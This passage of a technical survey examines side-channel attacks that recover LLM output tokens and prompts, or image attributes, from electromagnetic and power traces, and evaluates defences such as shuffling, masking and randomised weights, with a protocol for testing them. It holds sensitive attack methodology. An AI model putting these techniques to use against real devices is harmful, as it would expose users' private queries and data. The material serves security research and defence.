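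They have better evidence about where the leakage comes from. They matched the recording to the steps of the program and found that the informative part, the middle third, coincides with the multiplications. Before that, the program does scheduling and loads weights, and afterwards it converts the results back to ordinary numbers. Grad-CAM picked out the same region as their test with hidden tiles. Finding the information in one region also counts somewhat against equipment drift as the explanation, because a slow change should affect the whole recording. It doesn't rule drift out, and they don't state the order in which they recorded the keywords.

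### Words outside the list

A language model in normal use generates many words outside the 50 that the attack network was trained on. Alhalawani and colleagues tested the network on traces of three kinds of new words: medical terms, words that language models often use, and random English words. The network's confidence was lower for the frequent and random words than for its training words, but it was just as high for many of the medical terms.

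An attacker who wants the exact word can't rely on high confidence to tell a correct prediction from a wrong one. Suppose a response has 300 tokens, three of which are on the list. If the network identifies those three correctly but confidently mistakes 5% of the others for listed tokens, the attacker gets about 15 false alarms along with the three correct readings.

The same behaviour is useful to an attacker who only wants the topic. A confident prediction suggests that the word was medical, even if the network predicts the wrong illness. Alhalawani and colleagues count this as a separate privacy leak. They show that confidence levels differ between the groups but don't report how often a cut-off would classify the topic correctly, so the size of this leak remains unknown.

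### Predicting the hidden state instead of a label

To get beyond a fixed list, Alhalawani and colleagues trained a second attack network to predict the 2,048 numbers of the hidden state. The attacker multiplies this estimate $\hat h$ by the public matrix $W$ and ranks all 128,256 tokens by their scores:

$$\text{trace}\;\to\;\hat h\;\to\;W\hat h\;\to\;\text{ranking of all tokens}$$

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the attack network in the small example predicts (1.6, 1.4) instead of (2, 1), the scores become 2.3 for "flu", 0.6 for "the" and −0.2 for "cat", and "flu" still ranks first. Doubling every number in the estimate would double every score without changing the order. Only the estimate's direction affects the ranking, so in the first version the network was trained to maximise the cosine similarity between its estimate and the true state.

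This method requires the attacker to know the matrix $W$ and the hidden state behind every profiling trace, whereas ScaAR needed only an attribute label for each trace. Both are easy to get for LLaMA, because anyone can download the model and run it in software. If a model's owner keeps the weights secret, the attacker would have to extract them first. The keyword classifier doesn't require this extraction if the attacker can run the model on their own device.

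On new traces of the 50 profiled keywords, the right token ranked first among all 128,256 in 94.3% of cases. The training data contained only one hidden state per keyword, so the network could get this result by identifying which of the 50 computations produced the trace and outputting the matching memorised state. The task may therefore have been closer to choosing from 50 tokens than from 128,256. The network needed more data than the classifier and recovered nothing with 250 traces per keyword.

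### Words the attack network has never seen

The harder test used 25 words that Alhalawani and colleagues had left out of the training data. The first version put the right token among its 100 best guesses for 11.8% of the traces, and the right token's median rank was 1,327.

Part of the problem was that all hidden states share a large component. Suppose two words have the states (10, 1) and (10, −1). A network that always predicts (10, 0) reaches a cosine similarity of 0.995 with both without learning anything about either word. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions, so the network can only do well by telling the words apart. Alhalawani and colleagues trained the network on differences from the average and added the average back before ranking the tokens.

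Earlier versions were trained with cosine similarity, which compares the estimate only with the states of profiled words. In later versions, the training program multiplied each estimate by $W$ and used the cross-entropy over the entire vocabulary, which rewards a high probability for the right token. An added penalty, called a margin, lowered the score of the highest-scoring wrong token.

| Training method | Right token in top 5 | Right token in top 100 | Median rank |
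|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | – | 11.8% | 1,327 |
| Cosine similarity, average subtracted | 2.6% | 28.7% | 443 |
| The same with a margin | 7.3% | 28.2% | 365 |
| Cross-entropy over all tokens, average subtracted | 0.0% | 63.8% | 55 |
| The same with a margin | 0.0% | 67.0% | 54 |

Random guessing would rank the right token in the top 100 for 0.08% of traces, with a median rank of about 64,000. The best version did far better, but it never ranked the right token in the top five.

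One possible reason is that the network learned to rank the 50 profiled keywords first for any trace, because every correct answer during training was one of them. An unseen word could then rank 51st at best, so a median rank of 54 would be close to the best possible.

The network may instead have learned a general bias toward health words, which would place many of them in the top 100 whatever the trace contains. In the first version, unseen medical words did rank higher than words from other fields. After Alhalawani and colleagues subtracted the average, the guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient", which fits both explanations.

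To test whether a trace depends on the particular word or only on its topic, a tester could check where another unseen medical word ranks for each trace of "clinic". If that word ranks about as high as "clinic", the trace reveals the topic at most. If it ranks much lower, the trace contains information about the particular word. Alhalawani and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Having only 25 words also limits the precision, even with thousands of traces, because traces of the same word tend to succeed or fail together. Based on the number of words rather than traces, the margin around 67% is about 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish the last two rows of the table. Choosing the best training method on the same 25 words also makes the result slightly optimistic.

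A list of 100 candidates could still be useful. Few combinations of candidates make a sensible sentence, so an attacker with a list for every position could use another language model to find the plausible ones. Alhalawani and colleagues recovered single tokens and didn't try this.

### From the hidden state to the prompt

The hidden state depends on the whole preceding text, so it may reveal the user's question as well as the model's next word. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents a method that rebuilds prompts token by token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an older and smaller language model. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) conclude in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that the last-layer states of GPT-2 are as sensitive as the original text. Both attacks use exact states read directly from the model, whereas an attacker with a probe has a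 noisy estimate.

Alhalawani and colleagues trained a text-generating network, T5, to reconstruct the prompt that produced a hidden state. The training needed no measurements, because they could run 2.55 million prompts through LLaMA in software and save the resulting states. They left the 17 prompts used in their recordings out of the training data. They then tested T5 on hidden states that the attack network had predicted from traces.

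Across 1,024 test prompts, the reconstruction contained the right keyword in 88.7% of cases. The wording differed from the original but usually kept the meaning. For "pregnancy", T5 produced a request to echo the phrase "hello pregnancy". Some failures were close, such as "influen" for "influenza". The model may write "influenza" as several tokens, so the hidden state would only have to make the first one likely. Other failures gave a different word, such as "sleep" for "sadness".

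Every tested prompt had the same form and only the keyword varied, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could read an arbitrary private question. A choice between 50 keywords carries less than 6 bits of information. The keyword was also the word the model was about to generate. Ranking the tokens directly already recovered it in 94.3% of cases, so the reconstruction gave the attacker little new information.

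The average similarity in meaning between the original and reconstructed prompts, 0.82, has the same weakness. A program that ignored the trace and always produced a request to say "hello" plus some word would probably score well. Alhalawani and colleagues generated 136,000 of the training prompts by inserting words into generic phrases, and some of these may have resembled the tested sentence.

A harder test would put the private detail in the question but not in the answer. For example, someone might mention an HIV diagnosis and ask whether they can take a certain painkiller, and the model might begin its reply with "Yes". It is an open question whether the diagnosis can be recovered from the signal emitted as the model generates that first word.

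In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test with power measurements. Some newer language models compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, called the recurrent state, which they read at every step. Fu and colleagues gave a model invented personal histories, each with one of four private conditions, and saved the recurrent state before anyone asked about the condition. They then ran part of the calculation that reads this state on an FPGA.

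Fu and colleagues trained their attack on several hundred histories, then reprogrammed the board and tested the attack on 64 new people. It identified the condition for 47 of them, while guessing would get about 16. With extra control traces, which an attacker wouldn't normally have, the number rose to 51. Because these people played no part in the profiling, the attack can't have succeeded by recognising a repeated computation. However, the FPGA ran a small part of the model at a low clock speed, and the researchers averaged many repetitions for each person.

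### Conditions that the keyword study left out

Alhalawani and colleagues split one collection of traces into training and test sets. They report no tests on a second Raspberry Pi or in a new session with the probe remounted. When Liu and colleagues remounted the probe for a new session, ScaAR lost about four percentage points on an image classifier. Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that sessions and clock speeds would vary in practice and propose profiling under several conditions, but they didn't try it.

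A free-running clock would change the spectrogram. If the processor went from 1,500 to 2,000 MHz and the multiplication sped up in proportion, the multiplication would take about 17 milliseconds instead of 22.5. Its patterns would move closer together in time and up in frequency, and the attack network's training data included no such changes. The clock speed could also change during the multiplication.

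In an ordinary conversation, the keyword can appear anywhere, after any text, and may consist of several tokens. But the LM head multiplies by the same matrix however long the conversation becomes, so the part of the signal the attacker needs doesn't grow with the conversation.

As a simple first step towards realistic conditions, a tester can record traces with all 17 prompts, train the attack network on 16 and test it on the remaining one, then repeat this for each prompt. If accuracy stays high, the next test should use free-form answers that happen to contain the keywords, recorded in a new session on another board. If accuracy drops sharply, the network has mainly learned to recognise complete prompts, and the attacker would have to guess the user's sentence in advance.

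## Defences and how to test them

Designers can weaken a chip's signal, disturb its timing, or change the numbers the chip handles. Most designers who have protected neural network hardware wanted to keep the weights secret, so they tested their designs with correlation attacks or t-tests. These tests are weak evidence of whether an attacker can still find out what a user's photograph shows.

### Shielding and added noise

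A metal enclosure or an absorbing layer reduces the field that reaches a probe, but it doesn't stop an attacker who opens the case. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes shielding as expensive, but says it adds almost no delay and is common in military and industrial equipment. A shield weakens the leakage and the chip's own background activity by the same factor, so it helps only once the signal gets close to the noise of the attacker's instruments.

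The chip can also produce extra noise. One design uses a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that never settles and so constantly switches and consumes energy. If the noise stays near one frequency, it covers only a few rows of a spectrogram and leaves the rest readable.

Halving the leakage relative to the noise forces a correlation attacker to record about four times as many traces. An attribute attacker has only one trace of each photograph, but can use more samples from it. In the t-test example above, 100 weakly leaking samples with independent noise gave an accuracy of 77% for two classes. Halving the leakage lowers the accuracy to 65%, and using 400 such samples restores it to 77%. Raw traces have millions of samples, so a moderate reduction in leakage may not be enough if many of them leak.

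### Random delays and shuffling

Random delays move each operation to a different time in every run. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) applied this defence to neural networks.

In *ShuffleV*, Narkthong, Luo and Xu (2025) show how such a defence can fail by attacking Ibex, an open-source processor core with an option to insert dummy instructions at random. One dummy instruction, a division, took 37 clock cycles, so the running times fell into separate groups. Keeping only traces of similar length gave them enough well-aligned traces for a correlation attack. An attribute attacker can't select traces this way when the device processes a photograph only once, but can profile runs of every length.

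Shuffling changes the order of the real operations instead. Suppose a neuron multiplies the inputs 5, 2, 1 and 3 by the weights 3, 1, 4 and 2. Before each inference, the chip draws a random order, then calculates and adds the four products in that order.

| Order | Products | Running total | 1 bits in all four products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 15, 2, 4, 6 | 15, 17, 21, 27 | 8 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 4, 15, 6, 2 | 4, 19, 25, 27 | 8 |
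| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 6, 4, 15 | 2, 8, 12, 27 | 8 |

When a device computes four products in random order, a given product comes first in only a quarter of the traces. Its correlation with the signal at that moment falls to about a quarter of its value without shuffling, so the attacker needs about 16 times as many traces. With 16 products, the attacker would need about 256 times as many.

ShuffleV is a modified Ibex core that shuffles individual instructions. It keeps four waiting instructions in a buffer and randomly picks one that doesn't depend on the result of another. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) builds on the same core but shuffles the rounds of a loop. It starts at a random round and works through the loop in small blocks, each in random order. With 16 rounds and blocks of four, it might run rounds 3 to 6 in random order, then 7 to 10, and so on. PermuteV requires a modified compiler,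 while ShuffleV runs existing programs unchanged.

Both teams tested their cores with correlation attacks on electromagnetic traces from an FPGA. The attacks targeted the weights in a short loop of multiplications and additions, with five weights for ShuffleV and 16 for PermuteV.

| Protection | Result of the correlation attack | Cost compared with plain Ibex |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each weight recovered with at most about 1,100 traces | – |
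| Dummy instructions only | All five weights recovered with 10,000 to 37,000 traces | 37% more time |
| ShuffleV | First four weights narrowed to five equally good candidates; fifth safe at 1 million traces | 14% more time, 23% more logic |
| ShuffleV with dummy instructions | No weight recovered at 1 million traces | 42% more time, 23% more logic |
| PermuteV, blocks of four | Only the first weight recovered at up to 1 million traces | 4% more logic; running time not measured |

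On six complete image networks, ShuffleV without dummy instructions increased running time by 9% to 13%. Narkthong and Xu call PermuteV's delay negligible because the loop contains no extra instructions, but they give no measurement. PermuteV's result also depends on what the attacker knows, since an attacker who already had all the preceding weights could recover 10 of the 16.

Without protection, the attack needed 213 traces to recover the first weight. With PermuteV it needed 50,000, roughly consistent with the 55,000 predicted by the factor of 256. But with blocks of eight, which should shuffle more thoroughly, the attack needed only about 5,200.

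In the small example, shuffling changes neither the total, which is 27 in every row, nor the number of 1 bits in the products. In the PermuteV experiment, an attacker who knew the first 15 weights could recover the last one with 1,129 traces, because the final total doesn't depend on the order. An attribute attacker may also be able to use these unchanged quantities. If pictures of dogs tend to produce larger products than pictures of cats, the average signal over the whole loop can differ between them whatever the order of the multiplications.

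ShuffleV also shifts operations only slightly in time. Narkthong and colleagues measured shifts of up to 19 clock cycles, or less than 0.4 microseconds, for the multiplications in a neural network. Each spectrogram pixel in the keyword study covered 88 microseconds, so these shifts might hardly affect an attack network that works at that resolution.

### Masking

Masking splits each sensitive value into random shares that add up to it. For example, a chip might store the pixel value 85 and the weight 3 as numbers that wrap round to 0 after 255.

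1. The chip draws a random number, such as 200, as the first share.
2. It subtracts 200 from 85. The result, −115, wraps round to 141, which is the second share.
3. It multiplies each share by 3 separately. The results, 600 and 423, wrap round to 88 and 167.
4. When it needs the product, it adds 88 and 167 to get 255, which is 3 × 85.

In the next inference the shares might be 17 and 68. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the pixel's value, so a correlation attack on one share reveals nothing about the pixel. Step 2 still processes the unmasked pixel, so a designer who wants to protect the user's data has to mask the pixel as early as possible.

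The chip can do additions and multiplications by a known weight on each share separately, which roughly doubles the arithmetic. The activation function takes far more computation. ReLU depends on whether a value is negative, which neither share reveals on its own. For example, if the first share is 100, the second share is 153 for a value of −3, which the chip stores as 253, and 161 for a value of 5. In binary, 153 and 161 both start with a 1, so the leading bits of the shares are the same in both cases. The sign depends on whether adding the other seven bits produces a carry, as it does for 5 but not for −3. For every neuron, the chip has to compute this carry bit by bit without combining the shares, using fresh random numbers as it goes.

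MaskedNet and BoMaNet were early accelerators that used masking to resist power attacks on the model. Narkthong and Xu report that MaskedNet takes about 2.7 times as many look-up tables, the basic logic cells of an FPGA, as an unprotected version, and that BoMaNet, which masks an entire network, takes about 5.4 times as many. The added delay can be small; Narkthong and colleagues put it at 3.5% for this line of work.

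### Random weights on a finished chip

A manufacturer can't add masking circuits to chips it has already sold. Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for neural networks, also lacks suitable instructions for masking in software, and its compiler doesn't let programmers rearrange the existing ones. In *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI*, Dubey and Aysu (2025) therefore change the victim network. They train several versions of each layer's weights that work in any combination, and the device picks one version per layer at random for each inference.

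Dubey and Aysu tested the defence with t-tests of fixed against random inputs, and report no attack in their main experiments. In the 2026 version of the paper, the peak $t$ for a two-layer digit classifier fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first. They conclude that the defence protects weights but not inputs. ScaAR's attack network relied mainly on the victim's first convolution, so this defence may do little against attribute recovery. The defence reduced accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but it made inference take more than three times as long for both the digit classifier and a version of EfficientNet.

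Even the improvement in the second layer is hard to interpret. According to Dubey and Aysu's own analysis, switching between versions lowers $t$ by making the traces within each group more varied, while the difference between the group averages stays the same.

Suppose one sample averages 10 for dogs and 12 for cats with the first version of the weights, and 30 and 32 with the second. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a tester has 500 traces of each class. If the device always used the first version, $t$ would be about 63. Random switching lowers it to about 3.2, below the usual threshold of 4.5. But an attack network can identify the version from the sample's value, then compare that value with the midpoint between the two classes for that version, 11 or 31, and still be right about 98% of the time.

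### Removing data-dependent shortcuts

Some chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Maji and colleagues could tell from the timing which inputs were zero, and so reconstruct handwritten digits, though not ordinary photographs. A designer can prevent this by making the chip carry out every multiplication, but the chip then uses more time and energy.

Code that always takes the same time can still produce different signals for different inputs. Maji and colleagues wrote a constant-time version of ReLU that copies the sign bit to build a pattern of eight 1s for a positive number and eight 0s for a negative one. It then keeps only the bits of the number where the pattern has a 1, so 123 stays 123 and −123 becomes 0. But the two patterns have Hamming weights of 8 and 0, and a t-test on power traces could still distinguish positive from negative numbers. Their constant-time multiplication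 took about twice as long on one microcontroller, and a correlation attack still recovered the sign and size of a weight.

Balanced logic makes the same number of bits switch whatever the data. Mohammadi and colleagues say this takes extra chip area and time. It works best against measurements of the whole chip, because a small probe may pick up one wire of a balanced pair more strongly than the other.

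### What a failed correlation attack leaves open

A correlation attack tests one prediction about one intermediate value at one time point. It fails if a defence shifts that value in time or splits it into shares, even when other parts of the trace still depend on the user's data. A classifier trained on protected traces doesn't need that value and can combine many time points. It may therefore still infer an attribute of the user's data from a single trace, even if the defence stops correlation attacks that use a million traces.

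Results on ciphers show that this is a practical concern. Cagli and colleagues found that convolutional networks coped with random delays and an unstable clock. Timon showed that networks can outperform correlation attacks on misaligned traces even without a profiling device. His method also recovered keys from masked software without any knowledge of the masking scheme and without combining time points by hand. He could find where the masks leaked by measuring how strongly each sample affected the network. *Investigating Efficient Deep Learning Architectures For Side-Channel Attacks on AES* (2023) cites neural networks' success against highly protected implementations as a reason to study them in this field.

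Results from ciphers apply only partly to neural networks. Misalignment still made attacks much harder in Zhou and Standaert's tests, and an attacker on a cipher can compensate by collecting more traces of the same key. The two settings differ most for masking. Suppose each share moves one sample up or down by 0.1 standard deviations. The attacker has to combine the two samples, for instance by multiplying their deviations from the average, and the secret shifts this product by only 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 standard deviations. The attacker then needs about 100 times as many pairs of samples as they would need single samples without masking.

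An attack on a cipher can draw those pairs from 100 times as many traces, but an attack on a photograph has only one trace, and the attack network has to find the pairs using only labels such as "dog". Masking may therefore protect a photograph better than the cipher results suggest. However, a trace of tens of millions of samples contains a great many pairs, and only a test on the device can show whether there are enough for the attack to work.

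None of the evaluations above used a classifier trained to recover an attribute from protected traces. Mohammadi and colleagues mention no such test in their review of power and electromagnetic defences, and ScaAR attacked only unprotected devices.

### Testing a protected device

A test of a defence should give the attacker a copy of the protected device and time to learn how it behaves.

1. **Attack the device with the defence switched off.** If the attack fails here too, its failure on the protected device proves nothing. ShuffleV has a setting that turns the protection off, so a tester can make both measurements on the same chip.
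2. **Profile again with the defence on.** The device should draw new random numbers for every inference, and the tester should mix the classes while recording. An attack network trained on unprotected traces may fail just because the protected ones look different, and a real attacker would profile a device with the same protection.
3. **Retrain with more traces.** Suppose accuracy on ten classes is 12% with 10,000 profiling traces, 19% with 40,000 and 31% with 80,000. The first result alone would make the defence look almost perfect. If accuracy is still rising at the end, the tester has found only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. At the speed of Liu and colleagues' recordings, 80,000 traces would take between 16 hours and 10 days.
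4. **Try several attack networks.** These should include networks for raw traces and for spectrograms. On masked traces, the tester shouldn't stop training at the first plateau.
5. **Compare the accuracy with chance and give the error.** With ten equally common classes and 1,000 test traces, a result of 11% is compatible with no leakage, but also with a true accuracy of almost 13%. With 10,000 test traces the margin shrinks from about 2 percentage points to 0.6.
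6. **Combine several runs of the same input if the device allows them.** A user may open the same photograph repeatedly. Each run uses new random numbers, so adding up the attack network's log-probabilities can reveal an attribute that a single trace hides.
7. **Report the cost of the defence.** This means the time and energy per inference and any loss in the victim network's accuracy. Average power can mislead. ShuffleV drew less power than the unprotected core, but each inference took longer and used 14% more energy.
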